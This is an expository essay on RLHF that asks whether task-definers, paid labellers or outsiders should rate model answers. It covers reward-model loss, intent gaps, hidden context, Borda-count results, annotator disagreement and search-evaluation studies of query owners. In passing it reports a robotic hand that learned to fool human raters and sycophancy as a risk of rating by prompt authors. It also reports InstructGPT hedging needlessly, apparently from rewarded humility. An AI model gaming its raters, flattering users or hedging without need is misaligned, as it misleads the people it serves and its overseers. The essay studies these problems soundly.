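# Who should rate an AI model's answers: the people who set the tasks, paid labellers, or others

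## How ratings train a model, and whose intent they stand for

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model that has learned only this makes an awkward assistant. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more instructions to write stories.

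Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers as those people would, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The raters can be the people who asked for help with a task, paid staff reading someone else's request, specialists or members of the public, and another AI model can stand in for any of them. The raters' judgements determine what counts as a good answer during training, and this standard may differ from what the person asking wanted.

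### The three steps of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues used the technique to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model is now obsolete, but their account of the procedure is unusually detailed and still serves as a guide.

The procedure starts with contracted labellers, people whom a developer pays to write or rate answers under its instructions. They wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

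Next come comparisons. It is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, counts this among the core reasons why comparisons work so well as training material. For some 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's labellers saw between four and nine answers each and ranked them. A record of which of two answers a rater preferred is an item of preference data. Ranking four answers yields six such pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

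$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller ranked lower. The reward model's score for an answer is r_θ(x, y). The logistic function, σ, converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that a labeller prefers y_w. Because of the negative logarithm, a confident correct prediction adds little to the loss and a confident wrong one adds much more. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ gives 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores two points lower, σ gives 0.12 and the pair adds about 2.13. E is the average over D, the set of all comparisons. K is the number of answers the labeller ranked, and dividing by the number of pairs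 they form stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Networks trained this way are called Bradley-Terry reward models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes them as the most common kind.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a high score means "better than the alternatives the labellers saw", and a wrong answer can still win. The loss also turns disagreement among labellers into a score gap. If a certain kind of prompt has two readings, and seven labellers in ten favour the answer that fits the more common one, the loss is smallest when σ equals 0.7, which is a score gap of about 0.85 in that answer's favour. In the reward model, the writers who meant the other reading are reflected only in a somewhat narrower gap.

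In the last step nobody rates anything. The language model answers customers' prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then shifts the language model towards answers that raise, on average, this quantity:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely answer y is under the model in training (RL) with how likely it was under the model from the demonstration step (SFT). This term subtracts more as the new model drifts further from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training tends to find answers that score well only because the reward model has errors. Training for the final InstructGPT models also included some ordinary text prediction, to protect their performance on standard language tests.

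In this process, the person who wrote the prompt appears only as x, a string of text, while the rater supplies the label that marks one answer as better. The usual formal model of RLHF cannot represent a difference between these two people. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the model in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It has one human, H, whose desires fit some reward function, and the feedback depends on H, the example and random noise. They warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways.

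### Instruction, intent and interest

The goal of RLHF is commonly called intent alignment. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition, a system can make mistakes and still be intent aligned. An assistant who books the wrong restaurant because the message was ambiguous is still working for the person who sent it, and better information would have prevented the mistake.

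In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) focus on behaviour instead, and ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". A model that means well but misreads the request does not meet this second definition. Ratings bear more directly on it than on the first, because a rater sees the model's answers but not what the model was trying to do. A disappointing answer may come from a model that tried to serve the person asking but misread the request, or from one that has learned to please a typical reader, and a single rating cannot distinguish the two. From here on, intent alignment means the degree to which a model tries to do what the person giving it the task wants.

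What that person literally asks for may differ from what they intend and from their wider interests. For example, a tenant might paste in an email to her landlord about a broken boiler and type "make this shorter". Deleting the last paragraph would satisfy the literal instruction. Her intent is a shorter email that still gets the boiler repaired and keeps relations civil. Her wider interests may include something she has not thought about, such as keeping the dates of her earlier complaints in writing in case the dispute goes further.

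These layers correspond to three of the goals for an AI agent that Gabriel (2020) distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*: to do what I instruct, what I intend, or what is objectively best for me. His other goals are to follow the preferences my behaviour reveals, the preferences I would have if I were rational and informed, or moral values. Gabriel finds fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that extreme literalism is a mistake. The usual example is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Gabriel thinks following intent is also not enough, since people's intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful to others.

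Developers now write such distinctions into their guidance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to weigh the user's final goals, unstated standards and long-term wellbeing. Rating forms tend to be cruder. A form that asks only which answer is better leaves raters to decide which aspect of the user's intent to judge by, so one might reward the shortest email and another the one that kept the dates. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises alignment research for rarely dealing explicitly with the difference between values and preferences.

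The tenant is a task-definer, a person who has a real task and writes the prompt to get it done. The intent gap is the difference between what she wanted and what the feedback, or the trained model, treats as wanted.

### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

Such a gap between people could hardly arise in Leike and colleagues' scheme, because the user trained the reward model. They considered one agent and one user, and set aside whose preferences should count. Four years later Ouyang and colleagues, who included Leike and Christiano, adopted the same aim but had people other than the user give the feedback.

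Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. Labellers wrote some too, because customers seldom sent plain GPT-3 the kind of instruction the project needed. About 40 contractors did the rating. OpenAI hired them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test. It asked them to work out, as well as they could, what the writer of each prompt had meant, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear.

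The skip rule is sensible, but it catches only prompts that look unclear. "Make this shorter" looks clear, so a labeller who takes it to mean "as short as possible" has no reason to skip it, and the misreading goes into the preference data with the same weight as a correct reading.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in their section on evaluation that their labellers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so what a user intended could differ from what a labeller understood from the prompt alone. Elsewhere they add that labellers could not see the context in which anyone would use an answer. Early in the project, labellers also marked whether an output was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because, without that context, it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

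Labellers also followed priorities set by OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The instructions seem to have affected at least some of the finished model's answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because their instructions told labellers to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the model learned a preference of the researchers that few people asking such a question would share.

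The paper's best-known result comes from the same labellers, who preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They were outside raters, people rating answers to prompts that someone else wrote, so the figure does not measure what the customers would have chosen. That is not a reason to dismiss the improvement. When a prompt asks for a story about a frog, a story is a better answer than three more requests for stories on any reading of the prompt, and any reader can check whether an answer kept to a limit of two paragraphs. The difference between raters and customers matters more when both answers are competent and the choice depends on what the prompt's writer wanted, which becomes the usual case as models improve.

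Preference data is still used to train models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text used in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, though outsiders do not know how much of the newest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI. Many applications also show users two answers and ask which is better, so the person working on a task can again be a rater. *Users as Annotators* (2025) discusses this option and its main weakness, the lack of quality control over careless or noisy choices.

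### Three questions about a rater

People debating whether users or labellers should rate a model's answers tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the rater wrote the prompt, whether they actually need the task done, and whether they can tell if the answer is good.

A rater who wrote the prompt knows what it leaves out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that several outputs may be valid under different user intentions. For example, one user may welcome a detailed answer that another finds too long. The prompt's writer knows which they prefer, so an own-prompt rating, meaning a rating by the person who wrote the prompt, can carry information that even a careful outsider can't recover. But Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the writer of a prompt should rate the answers at all, because of the risk of sycophancy,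 in which a model learns to flatter people and agree with them.

The person who writes a prompt may have no real need for the answer. Some of InstructGPT's labellers were told to invent an arbitrary task, which made them prompt authors but not task-definers. Someone who invents a request for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler knows, in a limited sense, what they meant, but they have no broken boiler and expect no reply. When nothing depends on the answer, the rater may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That figure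 covers only judgements of harm, where opinions may be especially unsettled, so it is weak evidence about tasks like the landlord email. Still, someone who has to send the email has a reason to form a preference, unlike someone who invented the task.

Raters can also know what they want and still reward the wrong thing. A reward model learns from people's approval, and Casper and colleagues stress that training can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. They cite an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was meant to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewers and the object instead, which looked the same to them as grasping it. People who set the tasks can make similar mistakes. The tenant may be delighted with her short email and discover months later that it dropped the one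 date she needed. Her rating at the time can differ from her considered judgement, the verdict she reaches after checking the answer or seeing what came of using it.

Raters can have any combination of authorship, stake and competence. A housing lawyer who reads a tenant's prompt can judge the email better than the tenant can, but has to guess how much she minds upsetting the landlord. Her flatmate did not write the prompt but has a stake in the reply, because he or she lives in the same cold flat. A labeller who invents a boiler and a landlord has written a prompt but has no stake in the reply. Customers at work and contractors reading their prompts differ in both authorship and stake, and often in competence too, so a difference between their ratings has at least three possible explanations.

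## What is lost when someone else judges the answer

A few symbols are enough to describe how rating someone else's prompt differs from rating one's own. A task-definer has an intent, z, which covers everything that bears on which answer would suit them, such as what they need it for and who else will read it. They write a prompt, x, which conveys only part of z. An answer, y, then has some value to them, written u(y, z). Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, use a model of this kind. In it, a person with intent z prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

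$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid z) = \sigma\big(u(y_1,z) - u(y_2,z)\big)$$

where σ is the same logistic function as in the reward model's loss. Task-definers who rate answers apply this formula to their own z. Outside raters have only x, so they have to imagine an intent, ẑ, and judge by u(y, ẑ). Their guess draws on the prompt, the developer's instructions and their own assumptions about who would write such a thing. Some raters may not guess at all. When each answer has strengths and weaknesses, Ghafouri and colleagues write, annotators build a judgement from whichever aspect happens to stand out.

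So an outside rater can misjudge the answers, misjudge the intent, or both. Let Δ(z) be how much better y₁ really is than y₂ for someone with intent z, and let Δ̂ be the rater's estimate of that difference. Then

$$|\Delta(z) - \hat\Delta(\hat z)| \;\le\; |\Delta(z) - \hat\Delta(z)| \;+\; |\hat\Delta(z) - \hat\Delta(\hat z)|$$

Pitis and colleagues derive this bound for reward models, but it also holds for a human rater because it relies only on the triangle inequality. The term |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| is the error a rater would make even after learning the true intent, and expertise reduces it. The term |Δ̂(z) − Δ̂(ẑ)| is the error from imagining the wrong intent, which expertise does little to reduce. The tenant rating her own email avoids this second error, but the housing lawyer may not.

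### When the guess does no harm

A labeller's wrong guess about what the writer meant does no harm if the same answer is better under every plausible intent. Anyone who asks for the capital of France wants to hear "Paris", so the labeller doesn't need to know anything about the person asking. But someone who asks "What is a transformer?" may mean the electrical device or the type of neural network, and a labeller who picks the wrong one will prefer the wrong answer.

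Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, estimated how common such prompts are. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models and had GPT-4o sort them, allowing more than one label per query. About 27% called for a specific, concise answer, 76% were open-ended, 19% turned on opinion or personal values, 18% lacked essential information, and only 2% were ambiguous in the way "transformer" is. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, needed more context. Language models did all this sorting, and benchmark queries may not resemble what people ask at work, so the estimate is rough. But it suggests that plain ambiguity, which a careful labeller might notice and skip, is a small part of the problem. Most of these prompts are clear but leave open what a good answer would be.

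The researchers then gave raters follow-up questions and answers that language models had written, to see whether this context changed their judgements. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", the context might state that the person has high blood pressure. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. With context, their agreement with the majority verdict on the same answers rose by three to five percentage points, though none of these rises was statistically significant. They also cited style, tone or length less often as reasons for their choices. In one comparison, raters without context preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to those of Llama 3.1 405B by 59% to 38%. With context, the same answers split 46% to 36%, and ties rose from 4% to 18%.

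When only the human raters received the context, their preferred model did not change in any of the three pairings. Their preference reversed in two pairings when the models also received the context and could fit their answers to it. The experiment shows that raters fill gaps in a prompt with assumptions, and that their verdicts shift when context replaces those assumptions. Because the people described in the context were invented, the experiment cannot measure how far the original verdicts were from what the prompt writers wanted.

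### A wrong guess in numbers

Suppose many people paste the same government report into a chatbot and type "summarise this report". Of these people, 70% want plain language and 30% want the technical terms kept. The model can produce either kind of summary, and raters always choose the one that fits the intent they have in mind. Labellers see a dense document, assume its readers are specialists, and guess "plain language" only 40% of the time.

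Since training matches σ of the score gap to the share of raters who chose the plain summary, the gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{task-definers: } \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 \qquad\qquad \text{labellers: } \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41$$

The minus sign means that the technical summary gets the higher score. If training makes the model always produce the higher-scoring summary, the model will satisfy 70% of users when the task-definers do the rating and 30% when the labellers do. Even so, every labeller judged the summaries correctly for the reader they imagined.

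In practice the penalty for drifting from the original model softens this outcome. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate a well-known formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model wrote plain and technical summaries equally often. With β at 1, training on the task-definers' ratings makes plain summaries more likely by a factor of e^0.85, or 7 to 3. The model writes them 70% of the time, and the share of satisfied users is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence:

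| Strength of penalty (β) | Users satisfied, task-definers' ratings | Users satisfied, labellers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 31% |
| Close to 0 | 70% | 30% |

With a strong penalty, the model mixes the two styles in the proportions the raters chose. As the penalty weakens, the model comes to use only one style, and the harm from the wrong guess grows from 12 points to 40.

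Hiring more labellers would not help, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the mistaken 40%. A majority vote would make the error worse. If three labellers judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority verdict, the plain summary wins 35% of the time, and its score falls further behind, to −0.61. However, labellers do not need to know the true share exactly. Had they guessed "plain language" 55% of the time, the plain summary would still have led slightly, by 0.20, and with a weak enough penalty the model would have learned to write it every time. So in a choice between two answers, the serious errors happen when labellers are wrong about which intent is more common.

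High agreement among labellers does not rule this out. If all of them took the report's readers for specialists, they would agree perfectly and 70% of users would get the wrong summary. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers did. This is good evidence that the model had not just picked up the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labellers also read strangers' prompts without the context, so they could have made the same wrong guesses.

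### What the writer's own rating cannot fix

Replacing the labellers with task-definers corrects the mistaken 40% but doesn't help the people who want technical terms. Suppose a hospital manager who wants plain English and a statistician who wants confidence intervals send the same prompt, x. A reward model whose only information about the user is x must give each summary the same score for both of them, so training averages their different ratings. While the prompts are identical, no model can achieve more than 70% by writing one kind of summary or the other.

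The same limit applies if the developer tells labellers exactly what each writer wanted but leaves that information out of the reward model's input. The labels would then match the task-definers' own, but the reward model would still average them. To serve the remaining 30%, the model needs a way to tell the two kinds of user apart, such as a clarifying question or a reward model personalised to each.

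The averaging happens even when prompts are not identical, and in real use they rarely are. A reward model has to generalise from the prompts in its training data to similar ones, so it also blends the intents behind differently worded prompts when the wording does not show which intent each writer had.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model that averages over people's ratings may not even favour the answer with the highest average value across everyone who sends the prompt. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. By this definition, the task-definer's intent, the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed are all hidden context.

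Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, named after a voting rule. For an answer a, it is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of possible answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. So an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins on average. The theorem states that, given unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, standard preference learning ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

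This is because the loss function, ignoring a small technical term, is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so an answer that wins more comparisons must have a higher score, whatever people's reasons for choosing it.

With only two answers, this amounts to a majority vote. Suppose people ask for a dinner recipe, and the model can offer A, which has meat, or B, which doesn't. For 60% of them, A is worth 1 and B is worth only slightly less, at 0.9. The other 40% do not eat meat, so A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 1. If everyone picks the recipe they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. But A's average value is 0.60, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.94.

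Counting these votes differently would not help. In another population, 60% might value A at 1 and B at 0, and 40% might value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The vote would again be 60 to 40 for A, but A would now be the better choice, with an average value of 0.96 against 0.40 for B. Someone who has only the votes cannot tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method of learning from such comparisons can always recover the order of average values.

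Some users can lose out even when people rate the answers to their own prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is a slight convenience to most users and a serious loss to the few who depend on it.

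The recipe example assumes that people always report even a slight preference. If they sometimes choose at random when they barely care, the votes contain some information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, all values lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks A over B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where a larger k means more decisive choices. When k is 10, the meat-eaters choose A only 73% of the time and the others almost never do. A then gets 44% of the votes and loses, which is the right result. A wins only if k is above about 16, when the meat-eaters pick A at least five times in six despite the tiny difference in value.

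Unfortunately, this does not rescue the method in general. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by what they call distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method actually achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, they show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

however many people take part. At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get two fifths of the value they could have had. The proof constructs a small group who care intensely about one answer and a large group who are mildly against it, and balances their sizes until every pair of answers splits 50–50. The ratings then look like coin flips and contain no trace of the answer that would do the most good. RLHF's own worst case is worse than this bound, and it can grow exponentially with k once the drift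 penalty comes into play. These are results about the worst populations a mathematician can construct. They don't tell us how often real users resemble them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count and the average give the same ranking if hidden context affects every answer's value in the same random way, with no answer more divisive than another. This fairly describes raters who are merely tired or inattentive, but not the recipes, where a single answer is fine for one group and useless to another.

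When there are more than two answers, the method can favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups and three lengths of summary. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. Its lead is slim under the standard model of noisy choices, where it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. If everyone chose reliably, it would win two thirds. The result can also depend on which answers the developer shows. In another of their examples, the proportion of one lower-ranked answer among the sampled answers rises from 2% to 4%, and this alone changes which of the two leading answers ranks first. More data would not correct this, because the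 Borda count itself depends on the mix of alternatives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in real preference data. Anthropic had published a dataset in which raters judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was not. The reward model trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the unsafe answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness ratings did so in 52.4%, and the one trained on everything did so in 25.1%. The combined training data didn't show which standard a rater had applied. A variant that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and compared answers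 by the low end of the range, reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. The hidden context here was an instruction from the developer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about users' intents.

Whether the average is the right target is debatable. The average gives the most weight to those who feel most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the Borda count does not reliably follow the majority either. It can pass over an answer that would beat every other answer head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

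One partial remedy is to record who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can correct some of the error by pairing each rating with just one other rating by the same person. Having a person compare the same two answers several times also gives some indication of how strong their preference is, because they will change their choice more often when they hardly care. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repetitions per user and task would be enough. A user who clicks once on the better of two answers and carries on working provides only one comparison.

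### Why raters of the same answers disagree

All of this matters only if people who see the same prompt and answers often prefer different ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers, mostly to prompts from real users. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, the annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, they disagreed in 24%. These counts leave out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side considered their preferred answer significantly better.

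The researchers read 100 disputed examples from each dataset to work out the causes. An example could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
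| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The underspecified prompts have two or more valid readings, and each answer follows a different one. For example, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning a type of database software. One answer was written as a server introducing itself and describing its virtues, while the other was a command prompt ready for input. Anyone who wanted to practise database commands would need the second, but the annotators couldn't know whether this user wanted to.

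Underspecified prompts account for only about a fifth of the disputed examples, but the intent gap is probably wider than this category. The prompt's writer usually also has a view on how long and how technical the answer should be, and whether it should be a list. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preferences, but when a labeller rates an answer to a stranger's prompt, those preferences are the labeller's. A labeller who likes thorough answers will tend to reward them even if the writer had only two minutes to spare. The writer's own rating would settle many of these cases. It would be less useful where the annotators disagreed about a factual error, which the writer may be no better at spotting, or about a refusal, where other people's interests may also count.

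Standard reward models are also poor at detecting disagreement among raters. In theory, the gap between two answers' scores should narrow when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this gap could identify the disputed pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Standard reward models trained on majority verdicts scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's verdict did not help, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49. One likely reason is that a reward model gets only a few verdicts on each prompt and has to infer the rest from similar prompts. The researchers' own reward models, which predict a spread of scores instead of a single number, did better, scoring between 0.58 and 0.65.

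## Studies in which authors and outsiders judged the same material

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, researchers cannot tell from the votes which annotators understood the person who wrote the prompt. To find out, they need that person's own judgment of the same answers. Search engine researchers were making this comparison decades before chatbots built on large language models appeared. They test a search engine by asking someone to judge which documents answer a query, and that judge may or may not be the person who had the question.

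### Early tests in document search

Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, trace such comparisons back to Cranfield II, an early test of retrieval systems. The people who had posed the questions judged the documents first. Three others, two from the Aircraft Research Association and one from the College of Aeronautics, then judged the same documents. Cyril Cleverdon reported that changing the judges had little effect on how the systems ranked. In 2000 Ellen Voorhees reached a similar conclusion with data from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the American standards institute NIST.

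The rankings stayed similar even though the judges often disagreed about individual documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists the figures from Voorhees's study. The overlap between the judges' sets of relevant documents was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets, but the correlation between the system rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings can be similar despite these disagreements because they are based on averages over many queries. A judge who wrongly accepts a document gives credit to every system that found it, and over dozens of queries such errors tend to spread across the systems.

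This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who uses outside raters to decide which of two models is better overall, but less so for training, because a reward model learns from individual verdicts, including any mistakes the raters share. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give an example from web search. Some people type a query only to reach a particular website, and labellers who don't realise this fail to give the search engine credit for finding it.

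Individual systems can shift a lot even when the overall ranking is stable. Parry and colleagues asked eight researchers to re-judge text passages for a 2019 TREC collection whose queries are about eight words long and don't come with a description of what the searcher wanted. Neither the original judges nor the new ones had asked the questions, so the study compared outsiders with other outsiders. The overlap fell to 0.15, perhaps partly because the descriptions were missing, though the passages were also short and the judges used four grades of relevance instead of two. The overall ranking again barely changed (correlation 0.90), but some systems based on large language models dropped sharply. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same judgements had fitted some systems to the original judges' opinions.

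Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, tried to separate authorship from expertise by comparing experts who had created the search topics, experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor topic authors. Agreement between the groups was low, and swapping one group for another caused small but consistent changes in the systems' scores and rankings. The researchers concluded that people who are neither experts nor topic authors may not be able to stand in for the topic authors. A later review in Chouldechova and Mease (2013), *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, reports that the topic authors agreed more with their fellow experts than with the non-experts, so part of the gap came from a lack of expertise. Every topic author in the study was an expert, however, so no group corresponds to the many people who ask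 a chatbot for help because they lack expertise.

### Google's query owners

Chouldechova and Mease came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. They invited paid assessors in the United States to look through their own Google history and submit queries they had typed for personal reasons. The assessors submitted 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. In later experiments, assessors saw a query above two lists of ten search results and either picked the list they would prefer if they had typed the query or stated no preference.

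Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors from the same pool. The screen did not show assessors which queries were their own. Because the same people were owners for some queries and outsiders for others, a difference in general skill between the two groups is unlikely to explain the results.

In five of the six experiments the researchers knew which list should be better, because they had made the other one worse by tampering with Google's ranking. They gave a rating +1 if it favoured the better list, 0 if it expressed no preference and −1 if it favoured the worse list. Owners had the higher average score in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The differences look tiny, between 0.003 and 0.049 points, but they can have a large effect on how many ratings a company needs before it can be confident that one list is better:

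| How the researchers made one list worse | Ratings needed from owners | Ratings needed from outsiders | Significant difference in scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the top result but followed it with results 42–50 instead of 12–20 | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Swapped two results from places 2–5 with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| Moved results 11 and 12 up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 | No |
| Inserted result 21 near the middle of a list made up of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
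| Showed the results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | Yes |

The reason is that the margin of error around an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, n. To show that the average score is above zero, the margin has to be smaller than the score itself:

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n}} < \text{mean score} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{C^2}{(\text{mean score})^2}$$

Here C depends on how much the ratings vary and how confident the company wants to be. If outsiders average 0.10 and owners 0.14, with the same spread, the company needs about half as many ratings from owners as from outsiders. If the averages are 0.33 and 0.37, the same advantage of 0.04 reduces the number needed by only about a fifth. Owners are therefore most useful when most people find it hard to tell the two options apart.

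Authorship seems to have helped in more than one way. In the last experiment in the table, the worse list showed results for the query with a word removed, such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" without "Mastercard". Owners picked that list less often than outsiders did. In the first experiment, owners picked the worse list about as often as outsiders but were less likely to have no preference, apparently because knowing what they wanted gave them a reason to choose where others saw little difference.

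Some of the owners' advantage may have come from memory. They had already typed these queries into Google, and in three of the experiments the better list was Google's top ten, which they might have recognised. The researchers designed the first experiment to avoid this problem by making both lists differ from the original everywhere except in first place. Using owners in that experiment reduced the number of ratings needed by 21%, which is a safer estimate of the effect of authorship than the 41% and 44% reductions in the second and fifth experiments, where owners could have remembered the better list.

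The definition of a correct choice has the opposite effect. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it was the list that was better on average for everyone who might type the query. An owner with an unusual need might rightly have preferred the other list, and this would have been counted as a mistake. The experiments therefore probably understate how much owners know about their own needs. Their great merit is that, unlike most other comparisons, they don't assume that owners are right.

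In the sixth experiment, Chouldechova and Mease tested a real change that Google was considering. Outside assessors had disliked it in earlier tests, while live traffic data were much closer to neutral. The owners' ratings were also close to neutral. Google did not disclose the change or the traffic data, and the researchers admit that they cannot make this part convincing to readers. If their account is right, relying on outside assessors could have led Google to reject a change that its users did not mind.

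The sample also had gaps. Many assessors never completed their ratings, so the researchers could use only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment. Spelling mistakes were about half as common as in ordinary Google traffic. The researchers had discouraged assessors from submitting highly personal queries, which may be the ones outsiders understand least.

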